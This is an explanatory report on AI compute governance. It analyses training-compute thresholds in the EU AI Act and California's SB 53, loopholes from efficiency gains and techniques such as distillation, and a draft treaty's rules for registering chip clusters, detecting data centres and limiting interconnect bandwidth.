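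### The distance to the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap between Covenant-72B and the leading models of late 2026 is probably wider. Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as Llama 2, an open model from 2023.

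The main constraint is now the number of chips. Twenty sites with eight B200s each have about as much computing power as 360 H100s, while xAI had 200,000 chips at one site in March 2025. Better compression would do little to close that gap.

Estimates of how quickly internet training is catching up depend on which runs are compared. Training computation grew eightfold in about 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or roughly fivefold a year, while Epoch AI found 20-fold annual growth for internet training in general. If the frontier had stayed at GPT-5's level, a 140-fold gap would take about three years to close at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one.

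But the computation used for frontier training is growing too. If it grew fourfold a year, closing the gap would take more than 20 years at the slower rate and about three at the faster one. Volunteers and small companies will probably run short of chips first, as Epoch AI expects, but a wealthy developer that already owns many chips could disperse them.

### Large companies and dedicated fibre

Kryś and colleagues call training across one organisation's sites "distributed" and training on hardware that a community contributes "decentralised". The two share some techniques but create different problems for governments. A company that trains across its own sites does so mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to a single campus.

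Several companies had already trained this way by 2025. Besides OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Kryś and colleagues name Google's Gemini 1.5, and Transformer reports that Google also trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. The distances between the sites are not public. Transformer also quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

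A company with enough fibre may not need DiLoCo. A connection of 10 terabits per second would carry the 320-gigabyte update in about a quarter of a second, so sites could exchange updates at every step. Distance adds little delay, because light in fibre takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres. Equipment along the route also adds delays, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that these accumulate as the number of connections grows. Companies still build giant campuses when they can, which suggests that splitting a training run across sites has real drawbacks.

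In 2025, Epoch AI examined how far this approach could go. Its example, summarised in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, was a system of 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing a total of 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI concluded that such a system was technically feasible and would let developers get around the limits of local power grids.

These sites would be too large to hide. They would average about 435 megawatts each, enough for roughly 310,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Each would reach about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, three times the threshold in the 2023 executive order. A rule that applied to single buildings would therefore cover every site, but regulators would record 23 separate clusters, with no indication that they could work as one.

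The same rule can miss the system altogether if the sites are smaller. A 100-megawatt data centre has room for about 71,000 H100s, with a combined speed of 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is below the order's threshold. Ten of them on a fast private network would together have seven times the threshold, yet the owner would not have to report anything. Officials could find all ten from their power connections and satellite images. To count them as one system, officials would also need to know about the network and have a rule that took it into account.

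## 2024 to 2026: why a fixed threshold catches less over time

A developer can fall below a threshold without splitting anything. Training methods improve, so an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP later takes less, and the law leaves out some of the computing that makes a model more capable. These problems arise first with model thresholds, but also affect cluster thresholds because a smaller training run needs less hardware.

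### The model thresholds in force

Europe's threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is the lower of the two best known. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials have been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information or access to a model, seek its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

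California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two thresholds.

The European threshold has been in dispute for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by itself, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that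 the Commission had still not committed to an update in April. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

### Better training methods

Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP now will take 10^25 ÷ r^t FLOP after t years. If r is 3, that is about 10^24 FLOP after two years.

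The threefold figure is a historical estimate, and probably a low one. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms for language models were worth a doubling of computing every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. The rates lead to very different futures (the tenfold row is only an illustration):

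| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a 10^25 FLOP ability needs 10^24 | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 6 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^22 |
| 60-fold | under 7 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row can't describe a steady rate. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak performs 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in about 32 hours, and nobody has matched a leading 2023 model with so little training compute. But it is hard to say where in the range the true rate lies. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Heim and three co-authors for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that experiments at frontier scale are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

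Even the threefold rate compounds to 27-fold in the three years after a 2023 threshold was set. A developer who stays just under 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 could then match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, well above both the European and the Californian thresholds.

Meanwhile, the number of models above the European threshold is rising, because the computing developers use for their largest runs has also been growing four to five times a year. About 20 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens more within months, and projections by Heim and his co-authors for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Many of the models added each year are unremarkable by current standards, and developers can do more and more without reaching the threshold.

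Efficiency gains also make splitting easier or unnecessary. After about two years at the threefold rate, a run that once had to be divided among ten small clusters fits on one of them. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, concludes that governments that want the option of halting AI development would have to keep lowering the training limit and monitoring smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computing would probably stop working altogether.

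Barnett proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and Barnett accepts that it would be hard to enforce across borders. But the proposal follows from the arithmetic, since a government that relies on a fixed threshold for many years is assuming that someone will stop training methods from improving.

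### Faster chips

Hardware progress, by contrast, reduces the number of chips that fit under a fixed limit. A draft treaty from 2025 sets its limit for unregistered clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, which is a TPP of 253,312. The conversion Harithas used for the AI Diffusion Rule implies a TPP of about 35,900 for Nvidia's newer B200. Seven B200s therefore use more than 99% of the allowance, and an eighth exceeds it. Every site in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight B200s, so each would have exceeded the limit.

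If the treaty had set its limit at 16 chips, the computing power it allowed would have more than doubled with the B200. A limit in TPP holds computing power fixed, so with each generation it applies to smaller and cheaper machines. It therefore covers more owners, most of whom have no plans to train anything dangerous. Officials would need to raise the limit to exempt these owners.

But better training methods are a reason to lower the limit. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a fiftieth of 10^25. If training efficiency triples every year, it closes that gap in about three and a half years. By mid-2027, a year of training on a cluster exactly at the limit could therefore produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2023. No single limit can satisfy both the small owners and the people worried about such a model.

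### Four ways to get more from less training

General progress helps every developer, but a developer could also use specific techniques to stay under a model threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four. The paper was written while the US executive order was in force. That order has since ended, so the paper's federal recommendations no longer have a threshold to amend, but its European ones still apply.

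| Technique | Possible saving in training compute | Does the AI Act count it? | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | not estimated | yes, before release | for the US order, count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Reusing a model | up to about 10-fold | not the earlier model's training | cover the new model if the old one is over the threshold, or divide the threshold by ten |
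| Expanding a model | 20% to 76% | the operations, but not the saving | a threshold of 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| More computing at the time of use | about 100-fold | no | add the equivalent amount of training |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The 2023 executive order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have counted it only if the starting model was already over the threshold. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then kept training it and called that fine-tuning. The AI Act and SB 53 both count fine-tuning, so lawmakers have largely closed this gap.

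Pistillo and Villalobos don't want regulators to count all of it. Most fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original computing, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. They propose a cut-off at the smallest change that reliably makes a model better. In the scaling data they use, a model's loss varies by about 1% by chance, so a real improvement has to be about 2%. Loss falls with computing to the power of 0.15, which gives

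0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more computing, which they round up to 15%.

The derivation treats fine-tuning as more of the same training, which it often isn't. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original computing. The cut-off also produces odd results. If a developer adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^25, the total is over 10^26, but the addition wouldn't count because it is only 13% of the original. Counting all the fine-tuning that a large developer does on its own models would be simpler, since the developer has to track that spending anyway.

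Fine-tuning by a second company is harder to deal with. Under an approach outlined by the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a business that modifies someone else's model is presumed to be the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither company has passed its own limit, and it isn't obvious who would have to report the model. The AI Office knew of no modification large enough to meet the one-third test.

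One way to reuse a finished model is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from answers or scores that the "teacher" model produces. Kickstarting and reincarnation are similar methods in reinforcement learning, and experiments with them matched earlier results with roughly a tenth of the training. Pistillo and Villalobos present weaker evidence for language models. Their own comparison of distilled and ordinary models shows a saving of 60%, or 2.5-fold, so a tenfold saving is better read as an upper limit.

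A developer could start from a model below the threshold and use one of these methods to match a much larger model without passing 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos propose, as one remedy, a threshold ten times lower for all reused models, which would cover many more developers. They also describe a developer who trains a very large teacher model, never releases it, and sells only a student trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Applying the rules to every student whose teacher is above the threshold would address this, but only if officials know the teacher exists.

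Heim and his co-authors would count less. They would include the operations a teacher model uses to produce material tailored to the student, but not those used to train the teacher. They would also leave out machine-written data that any model could reuse, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. This exclusion is in tension with the AI Act, whose explanatory text includes synthetic data generation in the count.

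Heim and his co-authors' rule for combined models is riskier. When a developer merges several trained models into one, they suggest counting only the largest, because merging doesn't add the models' abilities together. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10^24, although the developer had used 9 × 10^25. They acknowledge this loophole, but found no evidence that developers were exploiting it and preferred the simpler rule. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting split training also misses components that a developer trains separately and joins at the end.

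Expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training it further. If this saves half the computing, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 7.5 × 10^24 and falls below the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to allow for the largest savings. Their arithmetic is correct, but a law with a separate threshold for each technique would need a new threshold whenever someone invented a new technique.

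### Computing at the time of use

The fourth technique is the most troublesome because it needs no extra training. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing on a request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training. In mathematics and coding the trade-off extends further, with 100,000 to a million times more computing per request replacing a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training.

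A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP on a request. If the operator lets it use 10^14, it may perform like a model trained with 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat it as a 10^26 model, so it would pass the European threshold.

They concede that getting around a threshold this way may be uneconomic, since every answer costs a thousand times more. That is a real obstacle for a service with millions of users, but not for someone who needs a few good answers. A thousand requests at 10^14 FLOP each come to 10^17 FLOP, about four minutes' work for one H100 at 40% utilisation. Timing is also a problem, because the developer can report its training total before release, but users decide later how many attempts to make. A regulator would therefore have to pick a standard level of use and apply it to every model.

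Running a model during training is different, and there is a strong case for counting it. Heim and his co-authors give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took 10^11. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed 99.8% of the computation. Heim and his co-authors would count both, which matters now that developers train reasoning models by having them make many attempts at a task.

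### Raising, lowering or indexing the number

Heim and his co-authors recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, largely for practical reasons, to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. That is fewer than two people per model if there are 20 models to examine, and one person for every five or six models if there are 200. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report that calls for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

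At the recommended threshold of 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right, even though it was surely among the 20 most advanced models of its year. A threshold chosen to suit an office's staffing may not reflect how dangerous the models are. Hiring more evaluators would be a better first step.

Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains has the opposite problem, because it can catch too many models. If the threshold falls threefold each year, 10^25 in 2023 becomes 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. Hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 by the end of 2024, many of them old and familiar. Heim and his co-authors would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and they note that regulators might then need to exclude older models by date.

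A relative threshold, set for example at a tenth of the largest known training run, would keep the number of covered models manageable without constant amendments. But it would also let the ability of models below the threshold rise faster than a fixed threshold would. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, the threshold after two years is 1.6 × 10^27. Methods are by then nine times more efficient, so a model just under the threshold is equivalent to one trained with 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. That is 144 times the original threshold, compared with nine times if the threshold had stayed fixed. Leading companies could also influence the rule by choosing which runs to disclose.

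*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses two other adjustments. One is to index the threshold to a base year, as economists adjust prices for inflation, so that the law might refer to 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency". There is no agreed way to calculate this. With Barnett's range of estimates, the adjusted threshold after one year could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

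The other adjustment adds a condition on cost. SB 1047 would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. This condition protects small developers by exempting more models as prices fall. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so the rule would no longer cover the model, however capable, once an hour cost less than about $1.42.

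That leaves regular review by people who understand the technology. Heim and his co-authors suggest reviews twice a year and lean towards a permanent expert body. Regular review is probably the best option, but it depends on officials acting. The Commission has had the power to amend its threshold throughout the dispute, but as of July 2026 it had not changed the number lawmakers agreed for the Act in December 2023.

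### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of model thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold should only select models for tests of what they can do. Such tests are expensive, lack common standards and can't begin until the model exists. By contrast, a developer can estimate the number of training operations before training, and outsiders can check it afterwards. If the threshold selects a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation.

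Even under this defence, computing power isn't a measure of danger, since some specialised models in biology need very little of it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) likewise finds thresholds useful for a first selection but insufficient alone. It assesses 20 ways to monitor or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already have in production, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

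The defence works much better for unnecessary evaluations than for missed models. A dangerous model below the threshold never gets the closer examination, and this kind of error grows as methods improve. Later improvements can add as much ability as 5 to 30 times more training, so a regulator worried about abilities at the 10^26 level could set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24 as a safety buffer. But the lower threshold would also cover all the small developers that the threshold was meant to spare.

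Under European law, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below 10^25 FLOP, but officials first have to notice it. Heim and his co-authors suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the computing power their developers declare, which could expose both false reports and unusually efficient training. This method would work for a model on public sale, but not for one its developer keeps for internal use.

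This criticism applies less to cluster thresholds, since they only identify hardware that could carry out a large run, and TPP measures that capacity equally well however training methods change. But the size at which a cluster starts to matter still falls. At the threefold rate, a limit that was right in 2023 would be 27 times too high by the end of 2026.

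## 2025: a draft treaty that defines a cluster by place, bandwidth and use

One way to account for better training methods is to set the limit on clusters very low from the start. The November 2025 draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets it at 16 H100s, and governments would have to register any group of AI chips above that limit. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far outperforms people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Barnett, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions.

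No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. It is still useful here because it deals with when chips in different places count as one cluster, a question the 2023 US executive order did not address.

### The training limits and the register

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is a tenth of the European threshold, and some existing models exceed it, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to show its code and training data to the treaty's technical body, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Under these limits, INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10^22 FLOP) would have needed permission, as would Covenant-72B,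 which used about half of the permitted maximum.

The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published many of them, so a ban on using them would be hopeless. The draft also counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation in training totals, so a developer can't halve its total by switching from 16-bit numbers.

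To enforce these limits, governments need to know where the chips are. The draft therefore defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount 16 H100s have. The memory test is meant to make split training harder. At 16-bit precision, the computing threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the cluster threshold in the US order.

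Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

### Three ways for chips to count together

Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same physical location, if they are in separate servers whose connections to each other total more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

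In the following cases, no single server or office exceeds the limit by itself:

| Case | Place | Bandwidth | Joint use | Count together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies each keep an eight-H100 server in one building, with no links between them | yes | no | no | yes |
| Two offices in different cities have 12 H100s each and a private 100 Gbit/s line that they use only for backups | no | yes | no | yes |
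| Fourteen sites in different countries, with eight H100s each, train one model over 500 Mbit/s connections | no | no | yes | yes |
| Two offices in different cities have 12 H100s each, ordinary internet connections and unrelated work | no | no | no | no |

The place test is the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to count. It also covers some harmless cases, such as the three companies that happen to share a building. The draft doesn't define "co-located", so an operator could argue that two halls on a campus are separate places. Winning that argument would have put the operator outside the US order's rule, but under the draft treaty the operator would also have to fall outside the other two tests.

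The bandwidth test counts what a connection can carry, regardless of how the owner uses it. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. But the threshold applies to the sum of the connections, and it isn't clear how to add up those that run through the public internet. The connections in the INTELLECT-1 run, the model for the third case, could add up to between 7 and 56 Gbit/s, so the same run could fall above or below the threshold.

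It is also unclear whether two sites perform a workload together if they answer questions for the same chatbot but each question goes to only one of them. If a developer trains a model at one site and then carries a saved copy to another to continue training, the sites need no network between them and would not count together under any of the tests. The ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would still cover the training as a whole.

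The two offices in the last row have 24 H100s between them. They could start training one model together without buying anything, and they would then be a covered cluster. An inspector who visited both offices would see the same equipment before and after the change.

The draft has a general rule against this kind of avoidance. Countries may not break up or reassign chips to get below the limit, and owners of small groups of chips may not move them between sites to defeat monitoring. As with structured bank deposits, the rule against splitting can be enforced only after someone detects it.

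### What a large site gives away

A large cluster is hard to hide. Colossus 2, which xAI operates, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Sixteen H100s need roughly 20 kilowatts, about 1/47,000 as much. A site like Colossus 2 needs substations and transmission lines, takes many months to build and gives off nearly all its electricity as heat. Satellites can photograph the construction and the power lines, and infrared sensors can detect the heat. Scher and colleagues point out that burying the lines would do little to conceal them, since the digging would be visible to satellites.

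Detection gets much harder as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked for the size at which each method stops working. The table combines their findings with the draft's estimates of training time, which assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation:

| H100s | Power, roughly | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | a very large site with its own substation |
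| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | cooling towers or large water chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kW | 117 days | ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 20 kW | 2 years | nothing distinctive |

Cooling equipment is the best clue. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres but need a cooling plant that would normally serve a far bigger building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with the sort of air conditioning found in 43% of US commercial buildings.

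The figure of 10,000 H100s for reliable detection comes from a single experiment with software that classifies satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Four sites are very few, and intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. If a government is trying to hide its data centres, however, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

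Electricity records don't reliably distinguish data centres from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, all of which draw much the same power day and night. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. The records can still give inspectors a list of places to visit, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter in case someone has converted it into a data centre.

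Even when officials find a site, its size shows only what it could do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. A serious training run can also draw a modest amount of power. Training the open language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which is ordinary for a commercial customer.

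Geographic concentration was good evidence of frontier training as long as developers needed all their chips on one fast network, but that need is weakening. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* examines whether Europe could combine separate data centres into one training resource, and finds that this would ease the shortage of power at any single site, though it would not make up for a shortage of chips. The same techniques would also help an evader who already had enough chips spread across small sites.

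This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following the chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so tracking would start at only a few places. But many chips have already left the factory. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that officials could trace most of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

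### Putting the chips back in one place

The draft would in effect require chips to be concentrated in large facilities again. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s could mostly stay where they are, monitored by inspectors and cameras. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move them into larger facilities, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Every facility might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it.

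This would give inspectors far fewer sites to watch, and it would let the authorities cut power to thousands of chips at once if a country broke the agreement. The greatest benefit is probably legal, because any covered cluster outside a declared facility would itself be a violation, and investigators wouldn't have to work out what it had been training.

The timetable looks too optimistic. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to consolidate everything above the limit, but the plan in the draft's appendix starts with clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, reaches those above 100 H100s by day 100, and allows two years for the rest. A country could be making good progress under that plan and still be in breach of the treaty after 120 days.

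### Slowing the connections between chips

Inspectors at a declared facility would still have to tell training from permitted uses, mainly running existing models. Bandwidth can help, because copies of a model must keep exchanging updates during training but don't need to communicate with each other to answer users' questions. The draft would let the treaty's technical body limit the speed of the links between chips so that the chips could run models but not train them.

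*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works out a possible limit, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters:

1. The operator divides the site into groups, or pods, of 128 H100s. Links inside a pod stay fast.
2. In conventional training, each pod has to send an update of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second.
3. A pod that answers questions takes in at most about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.
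4. Low-communication training might cut the traffic 10,000-fold, through exchanges that are 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller. It would then need 13.1 megabytes per second, or about 105 Mbit/s.
5. A limit of 1 Mbit/s in each direction leaves enough room for the questions and answers but makes even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

A run that would have taken three months would take 25 years. NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* describes a reference design with 400 Gbit/s ports, 400,000 times the limit.

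The example assumes a 10,000-fold cut in traffic, which is larger than the roughly 2,200-fold cut in the Covenant-72B run and so leaves some room for better methods. But each further tenfold cut would make the delay ten times shorter. The limit would also be awkward for honest operators, because loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days. Inspectors would have to open a faster connection now and then.

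A pod of 128 chips is also too large for this treaty. Under the draft's assumptions, 128 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about 91 days without sending anything outside the pod. Pods of this size would work well against a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take one pod 25 years. To enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, each pod would need to have closer to 16 chips. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 would still fit on 16 H100s, but operators would probably serve fewer users per chip.

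### RAND's fixed set

The idea of closed groups of chips predates the draft treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for comments on one version, and in 2024 researchers at RAND developed that version and called it a "fixed set". Each chip would communicate at high speed only with the other authorised chips in its pod. The bureau suggested limiting outside traffic to one gigabyte per second (8 Gbit/s), which is about 76 times what low-communication training needs in the Llama example.

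*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) doubts that fixed sets will be useful for long, because low-communication training needs much less bandwidth. This is a strong objection to a limit of 8 Gbit/s but a weaker one to a limit of 1 Mbit/s.

Nobody yet makes chips that enforce such limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates building them into chips as speculative, but considers limits on the equipment around the chips achievable in the near term. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists open practical questions, such as how to let an owner replace a broken chip without letting them add extra ones, and how inspectors can securely change the limit after the chips leave the factory.

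A small experiment supports the basic idea. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, connected two servers with two A100s each and measured the traffic between them. Conventional training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while answering text questions took about 10 kilobytes per second. DiLoCo, which exchanged data every 500 steps, cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to spot.

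The limit is one megabyte per second (8 Mbit/s). Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second (5.6 Mbit/s), which is within that limit but above the stricter one of 1 Mbit/s. A site that produces images might therefore need looser limits and closer supervision.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four chips in their experiment and did not test DiLoCo with compressed updates. They acknowledge that an owner could easily falsify the readings, because the monitoring software ran on the owner's machines. Reinforcement learning is a problem for any limit of this kind, since most of its computing looks like ordinary use of a model.

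### Why 25 Gbit/s leaves a gap

The 1 Mbit/s limit would apply inside declared facilities. Outside them, owners could use any connections they liked, and the 25 Gbit/s threshold would only determine which chips count together. In the Llama example, low-communication training needs about 105 Mbit/s per pod, less than 1/200 of that threshold. A hundred such connections would total 10.5 Gbit/s, which is still below it.

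If a developer spreads its chips over distant sites and uses ordinary connections, the place and bandwidth tests don't apply, which leaves only the test of joint use. By the draft's estimate, one group of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but twenty such groups working together would need about 37 days if they lost no efficiency.

Lowering the bandwidth test to 100 Mbit/s would not solve this, because the test would then cover almost any two offices with a decent internet connection and would no longer distinguish anything. Fast links are good evidence that chips could work together, but it is no longer safe to assume that chips need them to do so.

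Joint use is much harder to police than place or bandwidth. An owner can start or stop a shared job in minutes, and an inspector would need traffic records, the software or a witness to prove that the job ran. The cloud billing records that Seferis and Fist rely on don't exist for a small site that runs its own chips. Updating the register every 90 days is also too slow, since a run across twenty sites could begin and end between updates.

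Scher and colleagues seem aware of the gap. Besides the memory test, they would ban research on distributed training methods that could make unmonitored development possible, and offer whistleblowers asylum and legal protection. The research ban can't remove methods that are already public, such as DiLoCo. Whistleblowers are more promising, because a run across many sites needs people to set up and maintain the equipment, though a small team could do much of that work remotely.

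### Is a limit of 16 too low?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limit with those in other treaty proposals. Two of these would start regulating clusters at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Under the MIRI draft, a university with three eight-chip servers in its basement would have to move them to a declared facility, where foreign inspectors could monitor their use. The draft allows less intrusive methods for military and intelligence sites, but a hospital or a small company might also have good reasons to keep its data in-house. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse some of these powers, but argue that a race to build superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

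The number of sites may be a bigger obstacle than intrusion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 100 kilowatts, about what a 100-chip cluster draws. Many contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which do, and sites with 16 chips would be too small to appear in that count. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 6,250 groups of 16 at the lower figure.

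The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Each would need the unanimous agreement of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. This veto seems a worse flaw than the limit of 20. Finding small clusters would depend mostly on sales records, compulsory reporting and tip-offs, and on each government's willingness to search its own country thoroughly.

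Scher and colleagues describe the 16-chip limit as a best guess and expect it to be hard to enforce. They chose it partly because it would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their main reason is that it fits the training limits well. One group of 16 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so small experiments remain possible, but it needs two years to reach 10^24. They think the limit might have to fall to eight.

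The reasoning for a limit of 16 H100s holds if the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is right. A limit of 10,000 H100s, the size that satellites can reliably detect, would let an unregistered site break the ban in little more than a day, and even 100 chips could do it in four months. Critics who find 16 too low therefore have to challenge the ceiling. If it were 10^26 FLOP, an unregistered cluster could have 1,600 H100s and still need two years to reach it. That would spare most universities and small companies, but a site that size would still be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

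## 2026: what splitting would cost and which countermeasures help

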